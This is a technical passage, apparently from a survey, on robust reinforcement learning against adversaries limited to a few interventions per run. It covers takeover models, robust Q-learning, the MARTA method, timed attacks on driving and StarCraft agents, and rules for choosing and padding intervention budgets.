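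The same paper also considers an adversary that acts at every step but contributes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the action. If the agent chooses force $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$, the robot receives $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$. This suits a constant disturbance, such as the robot weighing more than expected. Because the two choices now interact, the agent may have to randomise, and each adversary update requires solving a small game.

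With takeovers, the planner has to specify only $\alpha$, not a whole uncertainty set, but takeovers cannot represent every danger. If the adversary can only choose the road in the driver's place, the worst it can do is choose the safe road, which costs 4. The fast road is then best for every $\alpha$ below 1, even though a strike on it would cost 10.

The one-step damage also limits the harm from random activation. If the agent follows the nominal optimal policy, the expected discounted number of interventions is at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, and each does at most $\Delta$ damage. The total loss is therefore at most $\alpha\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.01$, this bound equals $\Delta$.

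*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) extends the takeover model to an attacker that partly controls another agent in the same environment, such as a drone that interferes with an airport's radar. With rewards between 0 and 1, the victim loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of control at each step. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this bound is 200, twice the largest possible return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. $\epsilon$ does not limit the number of attacks in a run, although they call it an "attack budget".

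### Learning to expect a loss of control

An agent can prepare for takeovers without ever experiencing one. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, modify Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action and repeatedly moves it towards a target. The usual target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Their target also allows for a takeover in the next state $s'$:

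$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The agent has to know or estimate $\alpha$, but the environment can behave normally throughout training. Klima and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the estimates converge to the robust values for any fixed $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ shrinks to 0 during training, the estimates converge to the values of the nominal model.

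A grid where an agent walks past a cliff illustrates the effect. If the agent is right beside the edge, one takeover can send it over. One row further away, it would take two takeovers in succession, which at $\alpha=0.1$ reduces the immediate risk from 10% to 1%. In a similar test, two agents jointly steered a robot around puddles, with a penalty of 1 per move and 100 per puddle. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of six moves. With $\alpha=0.01$ the path still took six moves but kept further from the puddles, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it took eight moves.

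Klima and colleagues then trained each method for 100,000 episodes without attacks and tested it with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2. In the puddle world, robust Q-learning did better than the standard methods over the whole range. In the cliff world, it only matched the best of them at some attack probabilities, which they attribute to the small number of safe, short paths on that grid.

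Tessler and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. On Hopper, which they used for tuning, random activation worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. They kept $\alpha=0.1$ for the other robots, and on most of them the trained agents outperformed a standard one, both with and without disturbances. On a pole-balancing task, however, random activation gave worse results than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all. The tests changed the robots' masses or replaced some actions with random ones, so they do not show how the agents would perform against a real adversary.

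### One intervention under three different rules

A strict count, random activation and an average budget can all allow one intervention per run and still lead to very different guarantees. Consider again the agent that receives 100 unless the adversary disables both of its safeguards, in a run of two steps:

- **At most one intervention in every run.** The adversary can never disable both safeguards, so the agent is sure of 100.
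- **Activation with probability 1/2 at each step.** The adversary can act once on average, but with probability 1/4 it can act at both steps. The guarantee is 75.
- **One intervention per run on average.** The adversary tosses a coin before the run and disables both safeguards if it lands heads. The guarantee is 50.

The guarantee under random activation hardly depends on the length of the run. With $n$ steps and $\alpha=1/n$, the adversary has one opportunity to act on average, and the guarantee stays between 73 and 75.

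A price belongs with the average budget. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy for price $c$. Whatever the adversary does, the agent's expected return plus the expected price paid is then at least $V^c$. An adversary limited to $k$ interventions pays at most $ck$, and therefore

$$V_k\ \ge\ V^c-ck.$$

The proof uses only the expected number of interventions, so the bound also holds for an adversary that exceeds $k$ in some runs but averages at most $k$. The bound can therefore be far too pessimistic when the limit applies to every run. With the two safeguards, destroying the payoff costs the adversary $2c$, so $V^c$ is the smaller of $2c$ and 100. For $k=1$, the bound equals $c$ for prices up to 50 and $100-c$ above that. It is highest at a price of 50, where it guarantees only 50, although $V_1$ is 100.

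No other price could do better, because the bound must also hold against the adversary that tosses a coin. In a run of fixed length, the best price in fact gives the exact guarantee for an average budget:

$$V_k^{\text{avg}}=\max_{c\ge0}\,(V^c-ck).$$

For a fixed policy, the adversary's expected damage and expected number of interventions are both linear in how often it uses each option. By linear programming theory, the right price per intervention then has the same effect as a limit on the average number of interventions. The agent can therefore solve the average-budget problem without counting interventions.

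For the driver with six trips, the bound equals the strict guarantee for one, two and three strikes, because each strike takes the same amount from a fast trip regardless of other strikes. At $c=10$, $V^c$ is 60 and the bound is 50 for one strike and 40 for two. At $c=0$, the bound is 36 for three.

| Rule for the adversary | Two safeguards | Driver with six trips | Must the agent remember past interventions? |
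|---|---|---|---|
| At most one in every run | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Random activation, one expected per run | 75 | 50 | No |
| One per run on average | 50 | 50 | No |

The driver's figure for random activation uses $\alpha=1/6$. A planner who uses a price to avoid keeping a count should check whether interventions do more harm together than separately, because in that case the agent will prepare for clusters of interventions that a strict count would rule out.

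### MARTA: choosing when a teammate fails

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts a price on interventions against a team of cooperating agents. Its method, MARTA, trains the team to cope when one member malfunctions. At each training step, a learned controller called the Switcher decides whether a fault occurs and which agent it affects. A separate Adversary then chooses the faulty agent's action, either at random or to do the most damage, while the others carry out their own actions.

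The Switcher incurs a penalty $c$ whenever it causes a fault. In the training algorithm, a fault can last for several steps, until a random draw ends it, and the Switcher incurs the penalty again at each step. As $c$ approaches 0, the Switcher can benefit from causing faults everywhere, and the team becomes as cautious as in ordinary robust training. When $c$ is higher, the Switcher causes fewer faults. In Traffic Junction, a task in which cars must cross a road network without colliding, the Switcher concentrated faults at intersections and at the entry and exit points.

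The theory uses a Bellman equation of the same form as the one for a priced adversary. The value at each state is either the best value without a fault or $c$ plus the value under the worst fault, whichever is smaller. Mguni and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to a unique value, and that a version of Q-learning does too if it stores a separate estimate for every case. For linear approximations, they bound the error at $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error such an approximation could achieve, which is a factor of about 7 at $\gamma=0.99$.

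The proofs assume that the process is stationary and ergodic, that rewards have finite variance, and that every Switcher policy intervenes only finitely often. Stationarity is hard to reconcile with finitely many interventions, because a stationary process keeps returning to its usual states, and a Switcher without memory that intervenes in one of them will do so infinitely often. With finitely many states and bounded rewards, discounting alone ensures that iterating the priced equation converges. None of the theorems covers the deep neural networks used in the experiments, as the paper acknowledges.

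Another problem is that the equation adds $c$ to the value after a fault, although the team's stated objective contains only the team's rewards. For the driver facing a price of 8, the fast road is better if the price counts as income, but the safe road is better if only actual pay counts.

Because a suitable $c$ may be hard to choose, Mguni and colleagues also propose a version with a budget of $n$ faults. It adds the number of remaining faults to the state, as in the recursion for a count budget, and they extend the convergence result to it. However, their budget formula sums the faults over all training episodes, so it does not train the team for at most $k$ faults in each run. For example, with a budget of 1,000 faults over 10,000 episodes, the Switcher can cause dozens of faults in a few episodes and none in most others. In the 2022 paper by Mguni and colleagues, the corresponding budget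 applies to a single run, and a large penalty deters the agent from exceeding it.

### How MARTA performed

The experiments used the price version. Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to two standard methods for training teams, QMIX and VDN, and compared each combination with the original method alone. The tasks were Traffic Junction, SimpleTag (a pursuit game), a foraging game, and three battles from the video game StarCraft. Each result averages three training runs with different random seeds.

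| Task | QMIX alone | QMIX with MARTA | VDN alone | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 (+11%) | −40.1 | −24.9 (+38%) |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 (+45%) | 0.94 | 0.97 (+3%) |
| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 (+21%) | 347 | 420 (+21%) |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 1.14 | 2.45 (+115%) | 2.57 | 5.57 (+117%) |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.18 | 4.57 (+9%) | 5.08 | 5.58 (+10%) |
| StarCraft, mixed units | 4.87 | 6.08 (+25%) | 6.05 | 7.31 (+21%) |

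MARTA finished ahead in all 12 comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison. The largest gain, over VDN in the three-marine battle, is among the least certain because VDN alone averaged 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14. With eight marines, the gains are about as large as the variation between seeds. MARTA can also slow early learning. In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA finished with a better score than QMIX alone but performed 42% worse over training as a whole.

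Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with two methods designed for robustness. On SimpleTag, MARTA outperformed M3DDPG, which trains agents against adversarial behaviour by others. It did about as well as EIR, a method for teams with hostile members, when the same agent could fail in training and testing, and better than EIR in all four environments when any agent could fail at any step during testing.

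One experiment tested whether the timing of faults mattered by replacing the Switcher with a trigger that caused faults at random. On SimpleTag, the team trained with learned timing did much better. The paper gives no figure for the difference. It also does not say whether the two triggers caused equally many faults, so some of the advantage could come from the number of faults instead of their timing.

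In the main tests, faults occurred with a fixed probability at each step, between 0.1 and 0.6 depending on the task. The scores therefore show that training against well-timed faults helps a team cope with randomly timed ones, but not how well the team would withstand an adversary that chose when faults occurred.

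## What do experiments show about a few well-timed interventions against learned policies?

Driving tasks and team games usually have far too many states to compute $V_k$ recursively. Researchers therefore train an attacker that may act only a few times per run, and measure how much it lowers the score of a finished policy. In the single-agent experiments below, the attacker slightly distorts what the agent observes so that the agent picks a harmful action. When the distortion works as intended, the attacker in effect controls the agent's action.

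### How much damage a few moments can do

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of selective attacks. Other researchers had distorted every frame of a video game, but many frames hardly matter. In Pong, for example, the agent's direction makes little difference while the ball is far from its paddle. Lin and colleagues' attacker acted only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst, a sign that the choice was important. Across five Atari games, distorting 25% of the steps lowered the score on average as much as distorting all of them.

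Lin and colleagues first wrote the problem with a fixed number of attacks per game, but a game of $n$ steps has $2^n$ possible attack schedules. They instead had the attacker act whenever the agent's preference exceeded a threshold, which controls how often it attacks but sets no strict budget. Because the threshold is applied to each step separately, this method would miss an attack whose first step does no harm, such as the one on the two safeguards. A better plan might need attacks on far fewer than 25% of the steps.

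Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, trained an attacker that does plan around a budget. The victim is a simulated car that must turn left across traffic at a junction without lights, in runs of at most 30 steps. The attacker observes the traffic, the action the car is about to take and the number of attacks it has left, much like the augmented state in the recursion. It earns a reward only if the car crashes. The paper compares it with a constant attacker, which chooses its target actions the same way but disturbs every step.

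| Method that trained the car | Collisions without attack | Constant attacker: collisions (attacks per run) | Capped attacker: collisions (attacks per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL, designed for safe driving | 2% | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

The constant attacker averages fewer than 30 attacks because a collision ends the run. These figures are for one of two methods of computing the distortions. Averaged over both methods, the capped attackers caused a collision in 93% of runs with 2.6 attacks per run, and the constant attackers in 95% with 18.5. The capped attackers therefore came close to the maximum of 100% with only a few well-timed attacks.

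The aim of the attacks mattered more than their number. An attacker that pushed the car towards random actions made about 25 attacks per run but caused a collision in only 51% of runs. An attacker that could set the car's acceleration directly, as in the takeover model, caused collisions in 94% to 100% of runs with only 1.6 to 3.9 interventions per run.

A crash is also an extreme case, like a fall off a cliff, because the agent cannot recover from it. In lighter traffic, the capped attackers' collision rates fell to between 64% and 84%.

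Raising the cap had little effect on how many attacks the attacker used. Against the FNI-RL car, attackers with a cap of 5 caused collisions in 86% of runs and used 2.6 attacks on average. With a cap of 10, they caused collisions in 94% of runs and used 3.0 attacks on average. Each rate comes from 100 test runs, so the eight-point difference could be partly due to chance.

### When a cap seems to help the attacker

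Fan and colleagues compared capped and constant attackers in 24 settings, counting each traffic density separately. The capped attacker caused more collisions in four of them. The largest gap was against the SAC car, where one constant attacker caused a collision rate of 79% and its capped counterpart 98%.

A constant attacker that played optimally should not do so much worse than the capped attacker. It has to disturb every step, but it can aim a disturbance at the action the car has already chosen, which should change little, so it could come close to copying the capped attacker. Its training probably did not find the best strategy.

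*Shielded Analysis* examines the same effect in a model small enough to solve exactly. A defender must keep at least three of five networked hosts running and never let the database and its backup be compromised or destroyed at the same time. The adversary can spread to new hosts or destroy those it has compromised, and in the capped version it may choose "destroy" at most twice.

The paper proves that such a cap on the adversary's moves never shrinks the set of positions from which the defender can win. The algorithm starts with the positions that already break the defender's rules and works backwards. It marks a position as lost if the adversary has at least one move into the lost set, or if all the defender's moves lead there. Removing some of the adversary's moves therefore cannot add positions to the lost set. Of the 50,000 positions that do not already break the rules, the defender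 can win from 23,730 with the cap and from 20,526 without it.

The paper then trained both sides against each other by trial and error for 3,000 episodes, with ten random seeds. Over the last 200 episodes, the defender kept more hosts clean against the capped adversary (53.9%) than against the uncapped one (47.5%), as the theory suggests. For much of the training, however, the order was reversed. The share of clean hosts against the uncapped adversary rose above 75% within the first hundred episodes and did not fall below the share against the capped adversary until episode 1,769.

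The paper attributes this to the shift in exploration mentioned earlier. Only spread actions can compromise a clean host. They make up 5 of the uncapped adversary's 15 actions, but 5 of the 10 left to the capped adversary once it has used its two "destroy" actions.

At the start of training, half of all moves were random, so the cap raised the share of random spread moves from a sixth to a quarter. By the time the two curves crossed, only about a fifth of moves were random, and the uncapped adversary had learned to spread on purpose. It could also use its unlimited "destroy" actions to put pressure on the defender's safety rules.

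This explanation fits the numbers, but a more direct test would be to make the uncapped adversary explore spread actions half the time and check whether its early disadvantage disappears. Anyone who stopped training at episode 1,500 would have concluded that the cap made the adversary more dangerous.

### Why a learned attacker gives only an upper bound

Let $\hat\sigma$ be a trained attacker that respects the budget, and let $R(\pi,\hat\sigma)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ against it. The guarantee of $\pi$ is its return against the best attacker with the same budget, so

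$$\min_{\sigma}R(\pi,\sigma)\ \le\ R(\pi,\hat\sigma).$$

A low score against a trained attacker proves, apart from sampling error, that the policy is vulnerable, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is robust. *Shielded Analysis* notes that a policy that survives one adversary may fail against another.

The score does not bound $V_k$, the best guarantee any policy can achieve. It can be below $V_k$ if $\pi$ is mediocre and the attacker is strong, or above it if the attacker is weak.

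Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) show in *Sharpening the Spear* how much the quality of the attacker can matter. They allowed at most 4 attacks in a run of 30 steps and tested two tasks, the left turn and merging onto a main road. Without attacks, the cars crashed in at most 2% of runs. One group of attackers learned from scratch. A second group learned partly by imitating recordings of earlier successful attacks, and relied on them less as its own results improved. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

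| Car and task | Attackers trained from scratch | Attackers that also imitated |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 55% | 64% |
| PPO, merging | 83% | 83% |
| SAC, left turn | 72% | 81% |
| SAC, merging | 70% | 70% |
| TD3, left turn | 39% | 81% |
| TD3, merging | 66% | 56% |

The budget and the type of car are the same within each row. For the TD3 car turning left, testing only with attackers trained from scratch would have suggested that it avoided a collision in about 6 out of 10 attacked runs, but the other attackers show that the worst case is at most 2 in 10. The results of training from scratch had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in this setting, so a single training run could have been badly misleading.

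Imitation did not always help. When the TD3 car was merging, attackers trained from scratch caused more collisions. A tester should therefore train several kinds of attacker and keep the worst result for each policy, which tightens the upper bound but does not make it a guarantee.

The same problem affects estimates of how much of a constant attacker's damage a few attacks can do. Either attacker may be weaker than the best possible one, so the measured share can be too high or too low. The 2024 left-turn results are largely unaffected because the capped attackers came so close to 100%. The Atari figure of 25% is less reliable because it compares two particular ways of attacking, and a stronger constant attack might have done damage that the timed one could not match.

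### Training a team against a fixed number of attacks

An attacker can also help train policies. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, train teams for StarCraft battles while an attacker replaces some members' actions, up to a fixed number per battle. They cap the number because they expect an unlimited attacker to destroy the team's play.

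Their method, ROMANCE, addresses two difficulties. A learning attacker tends to use up its attacks at the very beginning, so the training nudges it towards holding back. A team that trains against one attacker may also learn to beat only that one. ROMANCE therefore keeps a collection of attackers and updates it in rounds:

1. It selects some of the most damaging attackers and trains them further against the current team.
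2. It adds each new attacker that behaves differently enough from the ones already in the collection. If two are too similar, it keeps one of them at random.
3. It trains the team against attackers from the collection.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that attacks on one member at a time are too easy to counter, because the others can come to its aid. A wolfpack attack first disrupts one member and then, for the next few steps, the members most likely to respond. WALL, the matching defence, trains a team against such attacks. The paper tested several training methods in six StarCraft battles, with five random seeds each. The table gives the average percentage of battles won, with "evolved attackers" meaning those of the kind that ROMANCE trains against:

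| Team trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (QMIX) | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Training against a limited attacker clearly helped, and it reduced performance little or not at all when no attack came. The benefit carried over to some other attacks better than to others. ROMANCE did well against the kind of attacker it had trained with, but against wolfpack attacks it did slightly worse than training with random attacks. WALL did best in every column, including the two for attacks it had not trained on. Yuan and colleagues report that their teams also coped when the number of attacks in the test differed from the number in training.

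Some of the wolfpack attack's strength may come from the number of actions it replaces rather than from coordination. The wolfpack paper counts each attacked step once, however many team members it affects, while Yuan and colleagues count every replaced action. In the battle with eight marines, a single wolfpack attack lasts four steps but can replace ten actions, so equal budgets under the two rules are not equally severe. In one of the six battles, the wolfpack attack did less damage to the QMIX team than the evolved attackers did.

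The column for evolved attackers may also be too favourable. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests on the same six battles, evolved attackers cut the QMIX team's win rate from 95% to 32%, but only from 99% to 70% in the wolfpack paper. The teams and attackers came from different training runs, and the budgets may have differed. Still, the gap is large enough that a win rate against "evolved attackers" means little unless we know how well those attackers had learned.

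The wolfpack attacker chooses when to start by predicting how much damage an attack would do at each of the next 20 steps. In the two battles where the methods differed most, the paper compared this with starting at random moments, keeping the total number of attacks the same. The chosen moments did more damage and produced more robust teams. The description of MARTA's timing experiment doesn't make clear whether it also kept the number of attacks the same.

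When the attacker concentrated almost entirely on the most damaging moments during training, the teams became less robust, apparently because they met too few kinds of attack. A mixture that favoured those moments but included others gave better results than either this approach or near-random timing. Teams also became more robust when the attacker picked its first target at random than when it always picked the most damaging one.

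These results don't isolate the benefit of the cap, because the methods in the table also differ in how the attackers choose whom to attack and when. A direct test would train the same team against the same attacker with and without a cap. The closest evidence concerns how many team members a wolfpack attack hits at once after the first. With eight marines, the team learned less when the attack hit four than when it hit three, which supports limiting the attacker. But in a battle with mixed units, hitting four gave the best results, so the right limit depends on how much disruption a particular team can still learn from.

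## How should the limit be set, and what happens if it is wrong?

When training a team, researchers can try several caps and keep the one that produces the best policy. But a planner who computes a policy for a count budget $k$ has to choose $k$ beforehand, by predicting how often the environment will deviate from the nominal model once the policy is in use. If $k$ is too large, the agent gives up reward for protection it does not need, and if it is too small, the guarantee $V_k$ no longer applies.

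### A rule for independent faults

Mannor and colleagues give a rule for disturbances that occur by chance. Suppose the environment departs from the nominal model at step $t$ with probability $\alpha_t$, independently of the other steps, and let $\mu=\sum_t\alpha_t$ be the expected number of departures. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual number is at most

$$\mu+\frac13\log\frac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,\mu}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right),$$

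where log is the natural logarithm. This is Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, solved for the number of departures. The planner needs to know how likely departures are but not what form they take, since the adversary chooses that.

For 100 steps with a 2% chance each, $\mu=2$. With $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 6.6, so a budget of 6 covers at least 95% of runs. An exact binomial calculation shows that 5 is enough, while 4 covers only 94.9%. The unrestricted model protects against the adversary acting at all 100 steps. At 99.9% confidence, the formula gives 10 and the exact calculation gives 7.

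The margin above $\mu$ grows roughly with the square root of $\mu$, so the limit is a smaller share of the steps in longer runs. Over 10,000 steps at the same 2%, the formula gives a limit of 236, or 2.4% of the steps instead of 6.6%. The formula also applies to deviations fixed in advance, with a probability for each state, and to fractional budgets, with $\alpha_t$ as the average size of the deviation at step $t$.

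*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses a probabilistic argument to limit the size of deviations instead of their number. Each of the $S$ probabilities in a distribution may move by at most $\tau$, and the absolute changes may total at most $\sqrt S\,\tau$. With 100 states, the total limit is $10\tau$, compared with the $100\tau$ that the individual limits alone would allow. The paper cites the central limit theorem as motivation, but the analogy is loose because the theorem describes sums in which positive and negative errors partly cancel, whereas this limit adds absolute sizes. A hundred errors of size $\tau/2$ would total $50\tau$ whatever their signs, five times the limit.

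### Clustered faults and deliberate attackers

The rule can fail badly when faults come in clusters. Suppose the 100 steps consist of ten blocks of ten, and each block has a 2% chance of being faulty throughout. The expected number of faults is still 2, but 18% of runs contain at least ten, so a budget of 6 fails more than three times as often as the rule allows. A budget of 10 or a single attack window of ten steps would each cover 98% of runs, and the window is often the less pessimistic model.

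A wrong estimate of $\alpha_t$ can also make the budget too small. If faults are independent and the true chance of a fault is 4% rather than the estimated 2%, 11% of runs will exceed a budget of 6 faults.

A deliberate attacker decides when to act and may do so as often as possible, so there is no $\alpha_t$ to estimate. The limit has to come from a real constraint, such as energy, access or detection. A jammer whose battery holds enough energy for six bursts has a budget of 6. If it can recharge, a minimum gap between bursts describes it better. An intruder with three stolen one-time passwords has a budget of 3 logins.

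Detection gives a probabilistic limit. If each intervention leads to the attacker's removal with probability at least $q$, whatever happened before, the attacker can exceed $k$ interventions only by escaping removal $k$ times in a row, which has probability at most $(1-q)^k$. With $q=0.3$, this probability is below 5% for a limit of $k=9$. The planner should base $q$ on the attacker's stealthiest option, since an attacker who knows how detection works will prefer it.

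### The inventory simulation

Mannor and colleagues tested different budgets on the simulated shop mentioned earlier, where an ordinary day brings 10 customers on average and an intervention brings a rush of 20. The shop can hold 20 items and starts with none. Each day for 100 days, it orders items at 5 each and sells them at 50. Holding $n$ items costs $2n^2$, and failing to serve $n$ customers costs $7n^2$. Any stock left at the end is worthless.

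In the simulation, each day's chance of a rush was independent of the other days. Mannor and colleagues tried three rush probabilities, simulated 100,000 runs, and compared the policies for different budgets with an optimal policy that took the rushes into account. A budget close to the expected number of rushes did about as well as the optimal policy. A budget of 0, which ignores rushes, and a budget of 100, which allows one every day, did worse.

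A rough calculation for a single day, valuing leftover items at cost, shows why. A shop that ignores rushes should stock about 10 items, and one that fears a rush every day about 15:

| Stock | Ordinary day | Rush day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | +156 | −450 |
| 15 items | −7 | +50 |

The larger stock is worth holding only if rushes come on at least a quarter of days. But ignoring rushes is also a mistake if they come on more than about 6% of days. Above that rate, an eleventh item is worth stocking because it costs about 9 on an ordinary day and saves 136 in a rush.

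The simulation measured average returns rather than whether a budget covers 95% of runs. With two rushes expected in 100 days, 32% of runs contain three or more and exceed a budget of 2. That budget may still give the best average, because the extra caution of a larger one gives up some return in every run.

### One intervention too many

After the $k$th intervention, a policy planned for $k$ interventions treats the adversary as harmless. In the six-trip example, a driver who planned for one strike stays on the fast road for the rest of the run after the first strike. This policy guarantees 50 against one strike but earns 0 against an unrestricted adversary, while always taking the safe road earns 36.

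The table shows what each plan guarantees when the adversary can actually strike up to the number of times listed at the top of the column. If the roads tie, the driver takes the safe one.

| Plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For no strikes (always fast) | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| For one strike | 52 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| For two strikes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
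| For three strikes | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Always safe | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The plan for three strikes starts on the safe road but can still earn only 12. This happens if a strike closes the fast road for the day and the driver counts every closure, even while on the safe road. Two harmless closures lower the count of remaining strikes from three to one. The driver then switches to the fast road for the last four trips and earns nothing on them.

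The driver can avoid this by counting only strikes that affect the road taken. A strike that changes nothing is the same as no strike, which the recursion already allows for, so the guarantee against three strikes stays at 36. The plan now earns 36 against any number of strikes. Grand-Clément's version of the recursion counts this way, and he notes that it is equivalent to counting every departure at the state. The two methods are equivalent if the budget is right, but they can give very different results if it is too small.

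In general, the loss from underestimating the limit depends on the one-step damage $\Delta$, the most that a single intervention can reduce the nominal optimal return. We can consider the sum of the rewards collected so far and the guaranteed value of the current position, both discounted to the start.

1. While the count $d$ is above 0, this sum never falls on average. The guaranteed value is the smaller of the recursion's two terms, so it already allows for the adversary's better choice.
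2. Once $d=0$, the agent follows the nominal optimal policy. The sum stays level on average at steps without an intervention, and each extra intervention lowers it by at most $\Delta$, discounted to the start.

If $m$ extra interventions occur, the agent's expected return is therefore at least

$$V_k-\Delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{m-1})\ =\ V_k-\Delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first extra intervention cannot come before step $k+1$, so the bound on the loss can also be multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Without discounting, the loss is at most $m\Delta$. For the driver who planned for one strike, this gives $50-10m$, which matches the table exactly.

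*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that, even with only two possible models, a nominal policy's worst-case return can fall short of the robust optimum by an amount proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the rate at which the full range of possible returns grows. When the driver's trips never end, for example, the fast road earns 0 against an unrestricted adversary and the safe road earns $6/(1-\gamma)$.

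The argument also applies when the number of faults $N$ is random. Without discounting, the average return is at least $V_k$ minus $\Delta$ times the expected number of faults beyond the budget $k$. With 100 steps and a 2% chance of a fault at each, that expected number is 0.54 for a budget of 2, 0.07 for a budget of 4 and 0.02 for a budget of 5. Setting the budget a few faults above the mean of 2 therefore removes nearly all of the expected loss, provided that the faults are independent.

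### Adding a reserve

One precaution against setting the limit too low is to plan for $k+m$ interventions instead of $k$. Mannor and colleagues suggest allowing one or two extra interventions for false alarms, and these can also serve as a reserve. If at most $k$ interventions occur, the reserve lowers the guarantee by $V_k-V_{k+m}$, which the planner can calculate in advance from the recursion.

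A small reserve may not help. In the driver's table, planning for two strikes is no better than planning for one in any column, and it is worse when at most one strike occurs. The extra unit makes the driver more cautious at first, but the driver still switches to the fast road once the count runs out. A reserve of two helps because it keeps the driver off the fast road. The planner should therefore check whether a reserve changes the decisions that matter.

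Policies that keep learning may cope better when the limit is set too low. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trained an agent against an attacker with a budget of 1, and the agent remained robust when tested against budgets of 3 and 5. However, the task was a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, and the budget limited how far the attacker could distort the rewards, not how often it could act.

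### Setting a floor

The planner can instead maximise the guarantee against $k$ interventions while requiring a minimum return against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose the driver's minimum is 24. The driver then takes the fast road whenever the pay earned so far, plus 6 for each later trip, is at least 24, and takes the safe road otherwise.

This driver still earns 60 without strikes and at least 50 with one. If the adversary strikes the first two trips, the driver takes the safe road for the other four and earns exactly 24. Compared with the plan for one strike, the floor raises the unrestricted worst case from 0 to 24 without lowering the guarantee against one strike. But the guarantee against two strikes drops from 40 to 24. A floor above 24 would rule out the fast road after a single strike, which would lower the guarantee against one strike to 36.

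The driver's choice now depends on past earnings, so the state must include a running tally of them. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* uses a similar tally in constrained problems and shows that policies without one can be suboptimal.

The closest published method combines the nominal return ($k=0$) with the unrestricted worst case. Xu and Mannor showed in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) how to compute the entire trade-off between the two when only rewards are uncertain, so the planner can choose a point on the curve instead of guessing a weight. In their machine-maintenance example, reducing the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7 raised the nominal cost from 16.8 to 18.8.

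When transitions are uncertain, they found that the best policy may depend on history. In their example, an agent goes to state A or B with equal probability. From B it always continues to C. From A it normally collects 10, but the adversary can divert it to C. At C the agent can take a guaranteed 5 or an option that normally pays 8 but pays 4 in the worst case.

The aim is to maximise the sum of the nominal and worst-case returns. An agent that came through B should take the second option, since $8+4$ is more than $5+5$. An agent that came through A can be at C only because the adversary diverted it, so its choice there affects only the worst case, and it should take the certain 5.

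*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes the strictest floor. It considers only policies with the best possible worst case, and among these it picks one that does best when transitions are not adversarial. This never lowers the worst-case guarantee, but it helps only if several policies tie for the best worst case. It doesn't help the driver, because always taking the safe road is the only way to guarantee 36.

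A floor on return can also limit the attacker used in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of the attack in each state so that a chosen share of the normal return remains achievable. A single strength for all states may be too destructive in some and too weak in others.

### Letting the guarantee weaken gradually

Both a reserve and a floor still depend on a fixed limit. Another approach sets a normal range within the physically possible range and requires performance to decline in a controlled way as conditions move beyond it. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) applies this to games with uncertain parameters. For a count budget, the normal range would be up to $k$ interventions, and the physically possible range would be up to one at every step.

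In *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) replace the size of the uncertainty set with a target return. The policy must meet the target under the nominal model, and the method minimises how quickly the plan's constraints fail as the true probabilities move away from that model. A target equal to the nominal optimum gives the nominal policy, and a lower target gives a more robust one. Ruan and colleagues argue that a target return is easier for a planner to choose than the size of a set.

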